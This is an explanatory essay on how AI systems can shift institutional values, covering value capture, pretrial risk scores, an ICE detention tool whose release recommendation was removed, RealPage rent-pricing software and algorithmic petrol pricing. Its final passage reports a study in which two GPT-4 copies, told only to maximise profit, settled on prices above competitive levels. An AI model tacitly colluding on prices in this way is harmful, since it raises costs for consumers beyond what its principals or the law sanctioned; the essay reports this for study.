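# Value distortions between near-term AI harms and long-term existential risk

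## What a value distortion is, and what lies between immediate and existential harm

A value distortion is a change in which values people or institutions hold, or in how much weight they give those values, caused by a process that those affected did not choose and would not endorse if they understood it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score, rank, recommend and advise in public agencies, markets, laboratories and private conversations, and critics allege that some of them change what people treat as important. Such a change can happen without injuring an identifiable victim or threatening human survival.

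In a hypothetical case, a statute requires a city housing office to award repair grants based first on how badly a household needs the repair, and second on how likely the builders are to finish within the year. The office buys a tool to score applications. Its old files list completion dates as structured data but record need only in inspectors' handwritten notes, so the score mostly predicts completion. Caseworkers may depart from the score, and sometimes do, and there is a decent reason for each refusal. But after two years the office regularly passes over families with collapsing roofs in favour of families with leaking gutters and a reliable builder, though neither the legislature nor the office decided that it should.

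### Values, weights and baselines

A value is a general aim or standard that a person or institution uses to judge options, such as fairness, liberty or honesty. The housing office has at least two values, relieving need and using public money well. A preference concerns one thing on one occasion, such as a caseworker's wish to fund one file rather than another, or to go home at five. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses "preference" more broadly, for four layers that run from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to values. It treats values as the most abstract layer, which shapes broad patterns of choice without fixing any single choice. This makes values hard to observe, because one decision isn't enough to identify a value, and a run of changed decisions may come from a change in any of the layers.

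Value weight is how much one value counts against another in actual decisions. Suppose that inspectors rate need and the prospect of completion, each from 0 to 10. Before the office began using the tool, one extra point of need made up for two missing points of prospect. A household with need 9 and prospect 4 therefore beat a household with need 6 and prospect 8, because its three extra points of need were worth six points of prospect and it trailed by only four. Two years later, one point of need makes up for only half a point of prospect, so the three extra points are worth one and a half and the first household loses. Nobody in the office has dropped relief of need as an aim, but its weight has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

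The baseline is the set of values or value weights that would have held without the AI system, which may differ from those that held before it. Suppose a newspaper had exposed a string of half-built repairs, and the office would have moved from 2 points to 1.5 anyway. The tool then accounts only for the drop from 1.5 to 0.5. The baseline is also distinct from what the law intended. If an office had already ignored its statute for decades, the tool could leave it just as far from the statute as before and cause no shift.

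A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them. If caseworkers come to assume that their colleagues go with the score, and that a supervisor will question anyone who doesn't, then following the score has become a norm. The norm can hold even if most caseworkers privately think need should count for more. The office's value weights have then changed without any change in the staff's own values, so a survey of staff opinion would not detect the change.

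Other fields also treat a change in the weight given to a value as a change of values. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity, defines *value change* to include both changed values and changed priorities among them, at scales from one person's lifetime to a shift between generations. "Value distortion at an intermediate level", however, is a description, not an established technical term. The nearest technical usage is "value judgment distortion", a category in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The category applies to one user in one interaction, and the distortion has to result from the AI's influence in that interaction. It excludes the housing office case because nobody in the office talked to a chatbot.

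### Three senses of "intermediate"

Discussions of AI often sort problems by date, which makes the middle a period of time. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Seth Baum (2020) defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers are building along a clear path, without needing a major research breakthrough. He defined long-term AI as having at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as whatever comes between. He drew these boundaries as of 2019–2020 and expected them to move. He also noted that writers variously draw them by calendar year, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. The same technology can fall in different periods depending on which dimension is used. For example, the American B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s and is due to fly through the 2050s, and Baum imagined it carrying the AI of 2020 until then, so that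 near-term technology would still be in use decades later.

Baum studied the medium term partly to find common ground between "presentists", who favour attention to near-term AI, and "futurists", who favour attention to long-term AI. He proposed the medium-term AI hypothesis, which holds that some intermediate period matters from both perspectives. Presentists might care about it because their existing concerns, such as social justice or armed conflict, arise then too. Futurists might care because the technology of that period shapes what follows. A summary from Baum's own institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), added that the society around the technology does so too. Baum allowed that the medium term might instead be a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. He looked at governance institutions, collective action, corporate development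 and the military, and found some support for the hypothesis, though the answer was unclear in several places.

The word can also refer to severity. A power failure that kills several thousand people is worse than one wrongful arrest and far less severe than extinction, but it may not change anyone's values. A shift in values may do very little damage or a great deal, so it has no fixed place on a scale of severity.

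The intermediate level is defined here by scale. It covers harm to institutions, markets and social norms, which lies above harm to individuals and below catastrophe for humanity. The housing tool is near-term AI by Baum's definition, and the harm in many of the files is modest, but it belongs at the intermediate level because the change shows only across hundreds of files. A reviewer would find a single refusal defensible, and would have to compare two years of refusals to see that need is now weighed differently against completion. Some effects start with individuals. A chatbot that talks a user out of an apology changes one quarrel, and this reaches the intermediate level only if enough people have such conversations that they come to expect less of one another.

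### When a change of values counts as a distortion

Values change all the time, often for reasons that nobody would want to block. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that generations differ in their values depending on the conditions they grew up in, and that people care more about close relationships as they age. Some institutions also try to change values deliberately. Schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive, and both efforts are widely accepted. A change in someone's values is therefore not objectionable merely because an AI system caused it.

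*Who's in Charge?* draws a similar line for chatbots. Its account of distortion excludes users who think over an AI's perspective and feel that the resulting view is authentically their own, even if they have changed position. It also excludes users who discover, with the AI's help, values they already held, and users who regret an action only because it turned out badly.

The definition of value distortion requires that those affected did not choose the process and would not endorse it if they understood it. The first condition alone would be far too broad, since nobody chooses their native language or the decade they grow up in. The second is harder to apply because it is hypothetical. Legislators who saw the new trade-off at the housing office might welcome the change, saying that half-built repairs help no one. In their view, the shift would not be a distortion, even though they did not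 choose it. Applicants with collapsing roofs would presumably disagree. The definition does not settle whose endorsement counts when those affected disagree, as they usually will in a public agency.

### Value capture

C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes one way such changes happen. In value capture, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still unformed. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified or numerical one. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning in the area concerned, without any adjustment to their own circumstances.

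Nguyen opens with two friends of a relative who, on holiday, skipped the opera because it offered too few steps for their Fitbits, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on the day's count. He guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but only the steps had a clear measure. This second-hand anecdote is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from a study of the *US News & World Report* law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which Nguyen retells. Before the rankings, law schools pursued different missions, and applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal education to choose one. Afterwards, judging by the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied, most applicants assumed the goal was to get into the "best" school, and used the ranking to identify it.

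The schools changed as well. A school that kept to a distinctive mission, such as serving a local minority community, fell in the rankings and lost donations and student interest, so most schools turned towards what the formula rewards, chiefly the grades and test scores of the incoming class and the employment of graduates. Nguyen argues that the students adopted the ranking as their value, whereas administrators may have responded to an incentive while keeping their own values. The distinction matters for almost any AI system that scores people or their work, because people who change their conduct under pressure can look from the outside just like people whose values have changed. Nguyen also cites a case without such pressure. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found governments intensely concerned with their rank on the United Nations' Human Development Index, although no concrete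 reward depended on it and its makers had published a lengthy account of how much the index oversimplified.

Capture can leave a person's stated values unchanged. An academic may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, while she judges each of her articles by its citation rate and writes the next one accordingly. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which a person describes a value as before but applies it using criteria taken from a metric. The housing office arguably fits this pattern, since its caseworkers would still say that need comes first.

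People often rely on numbers without any value distortion. Someone might aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether she feels better, and drop the target if she doesn't. She uses the step count as a proxy but keeps control over it. Similarly, an applicant who wants to work on immigration reform may consult the rankings because a prestigious degree brings influence, and still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches the work better.

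Nguyen attributes the problem to large institutions' need for numbers that mean the same thing to distant people who share little background. Such numbers have to leave out context. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert. Only people with local knowledge could administer such a measure. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a central office, but two equal grants in acres may feed very different numbers of people. Machine learning inherits this loss of context from its data. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of algorithms that predict student success and optimise for graduation rates, but do not measure a student's growth in curiosity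 or creativity. This example concerns what the data leave out, and does not establish that any student or university has come to value curiosity less.

Nguyen allows that value capture is sometimes acceptable. An off-the-rack value helps people coordinate but suits each of them less well, and he thinks a rigid shared target may be worth that loss for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He doubts it is for fitness or music. He recommends "value federalism", under which people pursue some values at the largest scale and others locally or alone. The same loss can occur when people help set the target themselves, which Nguyen calls value swamping. In a lightly fictionalised example, he and his humanities colleagues agreed on goals to put to their university's administration, including a 5% increase in faculty posts. They left out creativity in new appointments because nobody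 could track it over the years.

Value capture and value distortion overlap but are not the same. Nguyen counts cases as value capture even when people knowingly sought it, as many Fitbit buyers do. If those people would still endorse the result with full understanding, it is not a distortion. A distortion also does not require a metric, since a chatbot could shift what its user values through flattery.

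### Judging the process and not the result

Nguyen's complaint is about how well a value fits the life of the person who holds it. Nora Ammann asks how a person's values came to change. In her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. Legitimacy in this sense depends on the process of change, much as an election can be legitimate whatever one thinks of the winner.

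Ammann's examples concern people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that there is something in the music he cannot yet hear, and spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he hears it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs on its members. Both end up loving jazz, and there is nothing wrong with that, but they differ in how far they directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Ammann adds a person who starts with no view of jazz and becomes obsessed after a recommendation algorithm shows them a long run of videos. Nobody coerced this person, but they had not set out to learn anything either, and the algorithm was shaped more by the platform's commercial interests than by the viewer's interests. Ammann leaves this case undecided, which limits the account, since most of the AI systems that people encounter resemble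 the recommender far more than the cult.

The process is still worth examining, because someone whose values have changed will judge the change by the new values and probably approve of it, while their earlier self might have been appalled, and neither judgment obviously takes priority. Ammann also holds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes of value. A tool that kept the housing office's priorities as they were in some past year, while everyone concerned was rethinking them, could be faulted even if it changed no weights, because the priorities would still have shifted relative to the baseline.

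A sceptic will reply that critics build their own values into any such test without saying so. People rarely complain of distortion when a change goes their way. Someone who thinks the housing office used to waste money will call the tool a correction, while someone who cares most about need will call it a distortion. Both can appeal to what people "would endorse if they understood", and the sceptic suspects that "understood" here just means "agreed with the speaker".

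We can judge how values changed without agreeing on which values are correct. People who disagree about how much weight to give need and completion can still agree on whether anybody decided to change the weights, whether staff or applicants could have found out, and whether they could have contested the change. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a related argument from political philosophy: open societies contain lasting, reasonable disagreement about values, and stable coordination in them requires recognised procedures for challenging consequential decisions. The paper also gives a reason not to treat people's satisfaction with a system as proof that it serves them well, because the system may have shaped what they want.

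The reply only partly succeeds. It removes the need to say which values are right, but it relies on self-direction and openness to challenge, which are themselves values that a community built on obedience may reject. A test based purely on process also gives some unwelcome results. It would pass a cruel ideal that someone reached freely, and fail a scheme that made everyone peaceful overnight without asking them. The reply still requires a much smaller commitment than a full theory of the good, and the parties to a dispute over a housing office will mostly share that commitment already, though turning it into a practical test is a separate problem.

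### The near-term and long-term agendas

The near-term agenda, often called AI ethics, is research on the harms of deployed AI, such as bias, opacity and lack of accountability. Its advocates tend to stress that these harms are certain and urgent. Baum cites the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argues that AI already presents pressing challenges to individuals and society, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared attention to long-term AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A researcher in this tradition would typically ask whether the housing tool gives one ethnic group lower scores than another with equal prospects, whether a family can learn why the office refused it, and who is responsible for mistakes. The tool could do well on all three questions and still reduce the weight given to need.

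The long-term agenda, often called AI safety, is research on loss of control over advanced AI and on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It emphasizes extreme capabilities and extreme consequences. An early and much-cited statement is I. J. Good's remark that "ultraintelligent" AI could be the last invention humanity would need, as long as it was docile enough to explain how people might control it. The agenda includes risks that may be decades away. When Oren Etzioni played down such AI as unlikely within 25 years, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied, in Baum's retelling, that later events can still be worth caring about. A researcher in this tradition would have little reason to study a municipal grant office unless a shift like the one there could spread and lead to lock-in, a state in which values or beliefs have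 become very hard to revise.

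## Risk scores and the weight judges and officials give to risk

The housing office is invented, but American courts have used a comparable tool for years. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail, at home under conditions such as bail or a curfew, or at home without conditions. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes how courts produce the score. Pretrial officers check the defendant's record and usually interview them. The officers then enter details such as age, charges, past convictions and missed hearings into software, which compares the case with hundreds of thousands of older ones. The judge sees the result as a category (low, medium or high), a place on a scale, or a percentage. By 2022, eleven states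 used such tools statewide, and 228 counties in other states used them too. Most of the tools are fairly simple statistical formulas whose designers chose the inputs in advance.

A release decision requires more than this estimate. All 27 judges Esthappan interviewed in four large urban courts cited legal duties to protect public safety and to impose the least restrictive conditions that will bring the defendant safely back to court. The defendant is still legally innocent. Detention makes it harder to prepare a defence, strains families, and is associated with longer prison sentences and poorer job prospects. Statistics alone cannot determine how much of one person's liberty to give up for a given reduction in missed hearings. The judge typically has about five minutes to decide.

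### How an accurate prediction can change the weights

A simple model shows where a risk score can enter the decision to detain a defendant. Let p be the chance that the defendant will abscond or reoffend if released, H the harm that the judge attaches to that outcome, and D the harm that the judge attaches to detention. If detention prevents the outcome, the judge should detain when p × H > D, or equivalently when p > D/H. A judge who considers a failed release twice as bad as a detention should therefore detain when p is above 50%.

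Suppose this judge guesses that a defendant's risk is 60%, but an accurate score is 40%. The judge corrects the guess and releases the defendant, which is what advocates of the tools promise. But suppose that, after some months of reading scores, the judge has also come to treat a failed release as three times as bad as a detention. The threshold is now 33%, so the same defendant stays in jail even though the 40% score was accurate. If this is an error, it is in the judge's value for D/H, which the score does not estimate.

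*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) gives a psychological reason to expect such a move. Earlier experiments found that people, including judges and financial professionals, become more cautious when someone frames a choice around losses or prompts them to think about risk. A risk score quantifies the risk but not the considerations weighed against it. Esthappan's interviews suggest that publicity could also contribute. Judges dreaded news reports that someone they had released had hurt a person, and a release that goes wrong looks worse if the file contains a high score. They faced no comparable consequence for detaining someone with a low score. Both effects can occur without value capture, since the judge need not mistake the score for justice.

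### Green and Chen's experiment

A risk score changes people's estimates of risk, so a change in their decisions does not show that they also weigh risk differently. Green and Chen designed their experiment to separate the two effects. They recruited participants in May 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the responses of the 2,140 who finished and passed their checks. Of these, 1,040 considered whether to hold criminal defendants before trial. The other 1,100 considered whether a government should approve home improvement loans, where the risk of default competes with the aim of helping low-income applicants.

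Green and Chen built a risk tool for each setting, one from the records of 47,141 felony defendants and the other from 45,218 loans by a private lender. Both were about as accurate as tools used in practice. Every participant read a tutorial on the considerations that matter in the decision, including those other than risk, and then read short profiles drawn from a pool of 300 real cases. About half also saw the tool's prediction, given as a percentage in steps of ten, but got no advice on how to act on it.

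Within each half, three quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people, and one quarter estimated the risk for 40 people. Nobody did both, because asking for a risk estimate would itself have drawn attention to risk. Green and Chen instead took the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the deciders perceived, using estimates made with the score for decisions made with the score, and likewise without it. They then fitted this equation, leaving aside terms for repeated measurements:

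log-odds of refusal = a + b × perceived risk + c × score shown + d × (perceived risk × score shown)

Refusal here means detaining the defendant or rejecting the loan. If the score only improved people's estimates, c and d should be zero, since the same perceived risk would lead to the same decision. A positive c means people refuse more often at every level of risk, and a positive d means each increase in risk has a larger effect on the decision.

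In the pretrial setting d was positive. Each increase of ten percentage points in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. With the score, detention fell by 6.3 points for defendants at a perceived risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points for those at 60%. Overall, detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, but the greater weight on risk widened the racial gap, because Black defendants in the data had higher average risk and so gained less from leniency towards defendants who seemed low-risk. Green and Chen simulated the outcomes if the score had changed only the participants' risk estimates, and compared them with the outcomes of the participants' actual decision patterns. The change in weighting cut detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which added 1.9 points to the disparity.

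In the loans setting, c was positive instead. The score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at any given level of perceived risk, so an applicant with a perceived risk of 30% faced an 18.8% chance of rejection instead of 8.7%. The score also lowered people's average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. In the simulation, the better estimates alone would have reduced rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%, but with the greater caution they came to 23.2%. Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people already think about risk when deciding on detention, but less so when deciding on public loans.

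Seeing the score apparently changed how participants weighed risk in their decisions, but they did not seem to notice. Those who had seen it expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, and the two groups gave similar answers about how much priority decision-makers should give to risk and other considerations.

"Apparently" is needed because different people made the estimates and the decisions. The estimators could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to rely on the score that the deciders lacked. If the deciders on loans had largely disregarded the score, the rejection rate would have stayed about the same, and the observed rates were indeed close, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. The equation would still have assigned the estimators' lower figures to the deciders and shown a rise in caution that had not happened. Disregard of the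 score cannot fully explain the result, since decisions on individual applicants did shift somewhat in line with the estimates. Green and Chen also report that their data rule out the possibility that the score merely made people surer of their estimates. They call the average estimate a reasonable proxy. It may be, but the 8.3 points that they attribute to greater caution over loans depend heavily on it.

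### The immigration detention tool

Since January 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment nationally to rate people in its custody as low, medium or high on flight risk and on danger to the public. The tool originally recommended one of four options: detention without bond, detention with the chance of release on bond, release, or referral to a supervisor. An officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Koulish and Evans (2020) recount in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* that advocates for immigrants had hoped the tool would restrain detention. ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015, under President Obama, and the release recommendation on 5 June 2017, under President Trump.

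Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the second change by comparing decisions just before and just after that date. The officers and the people they arrested were unlikely to have changed much overnight, so a sudden change in decisions probably came from the software. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. ICE had also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

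*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) gives figures on what happened to people in New York whom the tool rated as low risk on both counts. Hausman wrote it for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against ICE, and had earlier worked as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union.

| Year | Rated low risk on both counts | Tool recommended release | Final decision: detention without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
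| 2013 (from 7 January) | 151 | 56 (37%) | 66 (44%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 (71%) | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 (64%) | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 66 (58%) |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 (61%) | 208 (85%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 158 (97%) |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 67 (96%) |

Over the whole period before the change, 53% of this group stayed in detention without bond, and afterwards more than 96% did. The yearly figures only partly support Hausman's statement in the declaration that the change in recommendations "precipitated" the change in decisions. In 2015 the tool still recommended release for 79 low-risk people, and officials released 29. In 2018 it recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 and referred the other 144 to a supervisor. Even if all 19 stayed in detention, supervisors must have detained at least 139 of those 144 without a recommendation from the tool.

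Officials had begun refusing more releases before the software changed. Koulish and Evans found that officials in New York overrode about 15% of recommendations for people with a low public safety risk in February 2017 and almost 40% by May, after new enforcement orders from Washington. The rate dropped in June, when the tool stopped recommending the releases that officials had been refusing. ICE treated overrides as a sign that the tool was working badly, which gave its designers a reason to fit it to officers' preferences. Changes to the algorithm in 2014 had already reduced overrides from nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year to 7.6%, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. Hausman's comparison around 5 June is still good evidence that the software had its own effect, though it added to a trend already under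 way.

### Distortion or policy

In Green and Chen's experiment, a prediction seemed to make people care more about risk. That mechanism does not explain the ICE case, where a person's risk came to hardly matter because officials detained almost everyone, whether the tool rated them low or high. Officials instead gave less weight to liberty after ICE's management removed the tool's option to recommend release. In ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, an ICE spokesperson confirmed the removal, but said that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility and that deportation officers always make the final custody decisions. In the New York records, Hausman found no recommendation to set bond after February 2015.

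Hausman describes the change as a policy decision that ICE carried out through its software. Because management ordered it deliberately, it is hard to call it a distortion from management's standpoint. There is also no evidence that officers came to value liberty less. They answer to their supervisors, and Hausman thinks their compliance may reflect this lack of independence.

The case for calling the change a distortion rests on people outside the agency. Those in detention did not choose it and had no way to learn of it. According to Koulish and Evans, the regulations also require ICE to decide case by case whether to detain people whose detention is not mandatory by law, and nobody amended those rules. Reuters reported the edit in 2018. Hausman wrote his declaration for a lawsuit filed in 2020. The plaintiffs argued that releases should have risen after 2017 because ICE was arresting more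 people who qualified, according to The Intercept (2020). Nearly three years after the change, the judge found that it was marked and that ICE had not explained it, and ordered ICE's New York office to stop using whatever stricter evaluation it had adopted in June 2017, according to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE’s ‘Risk Tool’ Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*.

In July 2025, by contrast, ICE openly issued guidance denying bond to all detainees who had entered the country illegally. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since held the guidance unlawful, as CBS News' *Federal Appeals Court in Colorado finds ICE "no bond" policy unlawful* reports, although two other appeals courts have sided with the government. By September 2026 hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy and the Supreme Court seemed likely to decide the question, according to Villagran (2026), in *ICE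 Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*. The 2025 policy was at least as severe as the 2017 edit, but people could see what they were contesting. The 2017 edit is best described as a deliberate policy that the software helped to hide, and the hiding is the part that resembles a distortion.

### Officials who discount the score

Green and Chen's results may not apply to government officials. Their participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had no legal training, professional pride or voters to face, and officials often ignore risk scores. Green and Chen accept that their results do not show how experts behave, but argue that judges are prone to many of the same framing effects and biases as everyone else. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made those judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to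 imprison a well-off one. This answers the objection about training, but the experiment did not measure the judges' own estimates of risk, so it cannot show whether the assessment changed the weight they gave to risk or only their predictions.

Evidence from working courts is mixed. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations. Records of actual decisions show less deference. Hausman collects override rates from earlier studies. In one setting, judges leaned towards leniency, rejecting 12% of recommendations to release and over half of recommendations to detain. In another, they leaned towards severity, rejecting 57% of recommendations to divert an offender from prison and 27% of recommendations against it. Judges' use of the tool also changed over time in Kentucky, where it rose sharply and then, as the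 court administration lost interest, fell just as sharply.

Child welfare workers gave scores even less weight. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave randomly chosen teams a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. Among 207 reports, the researchers found two in which a high score led the team to change its decision. Workers noticed very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they explained it away by saying that the tool relied too much on a family's history. They did not object to the tool in principle. The county had only just introduced it, so their habits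 may since have changed.

The objection therefore holds well for these caseworkers, less well for judges, and poorly for ICE officers, who almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Obedience to software alone does not explain this, because the officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release before it stopped making them. The ICE tool also recommended an action, whereas Green and Chen's participants and the Colorado teams saw only a prediction.

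None of these field studies recorded what officials thought the risk was, so they cannot confirm or refute a shift in weights like the one in the experiment. Low compliance with the scores does not rule out such a shift, because officials may use a score only when it suits them. One of Esthappan's judges said that when he had no time to read the file, he turned to the page with the number, and a high score then settled part of the question. Another set aside a low score in open court because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. If judges usually relied on high scores and set aside low ones, scores would add to the weight of risk even in courts that often overrule them. But the second judge also dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack, and a third cited scores to justify releases that victims opposed. Interviews with 27 judges cannot establish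 how often each of these happens.

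## Pricing software and the norms of competition in housing markets

Landlords, unlike judges, may openly pursue their own interest. Competition law requires only that they do so separately, which gives a landlord with empty flats a reason to charge less than the one across the street. Since 2022, American renters and governments have accused landlords of avoiding this competition by using shared software to set rents. Most of the lawsuits concern RealPage, a Texas company that estimates it has at least 80% of the market for such software.

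Two norms are at stake. The first is that rivals set their prices independently, which the Justice Department restated when it announced a settlement with RealPage: "Competing companies must make independent pricing decisions". The second is that landlords should care about keeping homes occupied as well as about revenue. No competition statute requires this, and landlords presumably did it mainly because an empty flat earns no rent, but it also kept homes available to people who needed them.

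### How the software sets a rent

The most detailed public account is the complaint that the federal government and ten states filed in January 2025, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint quotes internal documents and testimony, but no court has tested its allegations at trial. It describes two products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), as they worked before the settlement.

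Every night, landlords' systems sent RealPage a record of each flat, including the rent after discounts, the length of the lease, the layout, the amenities, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Anyone can look up advertised rents, but landlords don't normally tell competitors what rents tenants signed for or which flats will soon be vacant. The two products covered about 3 million flats. Other RealPage products gave the company data on more than 16 million, and its staff made over 50,000 calls a month to landlords to ask for more data.

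AIRM used these data in three stages. First, RealPage trained a model on millions of leases and applied the same learned parameters to every client in the country. Second, the software compared each building's lettings with its forecast every night, and used leases in similar buildings to estimate how many tenants the landlord would gain or lose at each price. From this it recommended a rent for each floor plan, such as all one-bedroom flats of a certain size. If rents in competing buildings went up, it recommended an increase even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance. Third, after the manager had entered a rent for the floor plan, the software priced each flat for every move-in date and lease length. It set higher rents for leases ending when many other flats were due to become vacant. If the landlord had switched on a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the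 software also counted competitors' flats, so their data affected the price even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

Some built-in rules favoured only the landlord. The software never recommended less than the lowest rent among comparable buildings, but it could recommend more than the highest. Another rule, called revenue protection, applied when the software predicted that a landlord would miss the occupancy target. It lowered the target and looked for the rent that would earn the most from the smaller number of tenants. Clients could not turn this rule off. Suppose a landlord with 100 flats can let 96 at $2,000 a month, collecting $192,000, or 92 at $2,100, collecting $193,200. The higher rent brings in $1,200 more a month and leaves four more flats empty.

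RealPage also made recommendations easier to accept than to refuse. A property manager could accept all of the day's rents at once, but had to give a written business reason for each one she refused. A RealPage adviser read the reasons and took disagreements to the manager's superior. An auto-accept function approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week by default. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that landlords who didn't want the function switch it on with a limit of 0%, so that they would only have to decide how far to raise the limit.

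Landlords accepted only 40–50% of the software's recommendations for new leases between 2017 and mid-2023, counting a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. The Justice Department notes that over 85% of final rents were within 5%. This is weaker evidence of the software's influence than it looks, because rents seldom move far in a day, and a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often have been within 5% too.

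### Effects on rents and occupancy

One landlord told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar. Without a comparison to similar buildings that did not use the software, it is unclear how much YieldStar contributed to the increase.

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim made such comparisons in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). They worked out by hand which management companies had adopted pricing software, and matched this to data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Rents in buildings with the software rose more in booms and fell more in busts than rents in other buildings in the same market. Occupancy tended to move the opposite way. This pattern suggests that the software made rents more responsive to demand, as its makers promise. But in markets where more buildings used the software, rents were higher both in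 buildings that used it and in those that didn't. Better pricing by individual landlords does not easily explain this.

To test whether landlords were coordinating, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand and calculated the markups landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and if those using the same software maximised their joint profit. The second assumption fitted the data better, and implied that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the added cost at $70 a month for the average flat priced with such software, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023.

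Both figures depend on a model of what landlords would have charged otherwise. Companies also chose when and where to adopt the software, and may have picked places where rents were about to rise for other reasons. The literature review in *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) describes a well-supported consensus that the software pushes rents above competitive levels, but notes that studies differ on the effect's size and mechanism. Three studies are a weak basis for a consensus, though some increase seems likely.

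### High prices without an agreement

RealPage's clients shared private data and sometimes talked to one another, so it is hard to isolate the algorithm's effect. German petrol stations provide a clearer case. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (first circulated in 2020), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany around 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had an almost complete record of prices.

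No register listed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if, within a short period, it abruptly made several changes, such as adjusting prices more often, in smaller steps, or faster in response to a rival. Stations that expect good business might be more likely to buy the software. To limit the resulting bias, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, which head offices largely drive.

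In the 2020 version of the paper, adoption raised a station's average margin by 9%, but only if it had a rival in the same postcode. Stations without a local rival gained nothing measurable. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, it should have helped those stations too. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted but did not change when only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other. Margins are a small part of the price of petrol, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage. The researchers could not observe the algorithms, so the learning remains an inference from the timing.

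LLMs can reach high prices with even less human involvement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market over 300 rounds. In each round, both copies received past prices and sales, along with notes they had written. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices settled above the level that economic theory predicts for competing firms.

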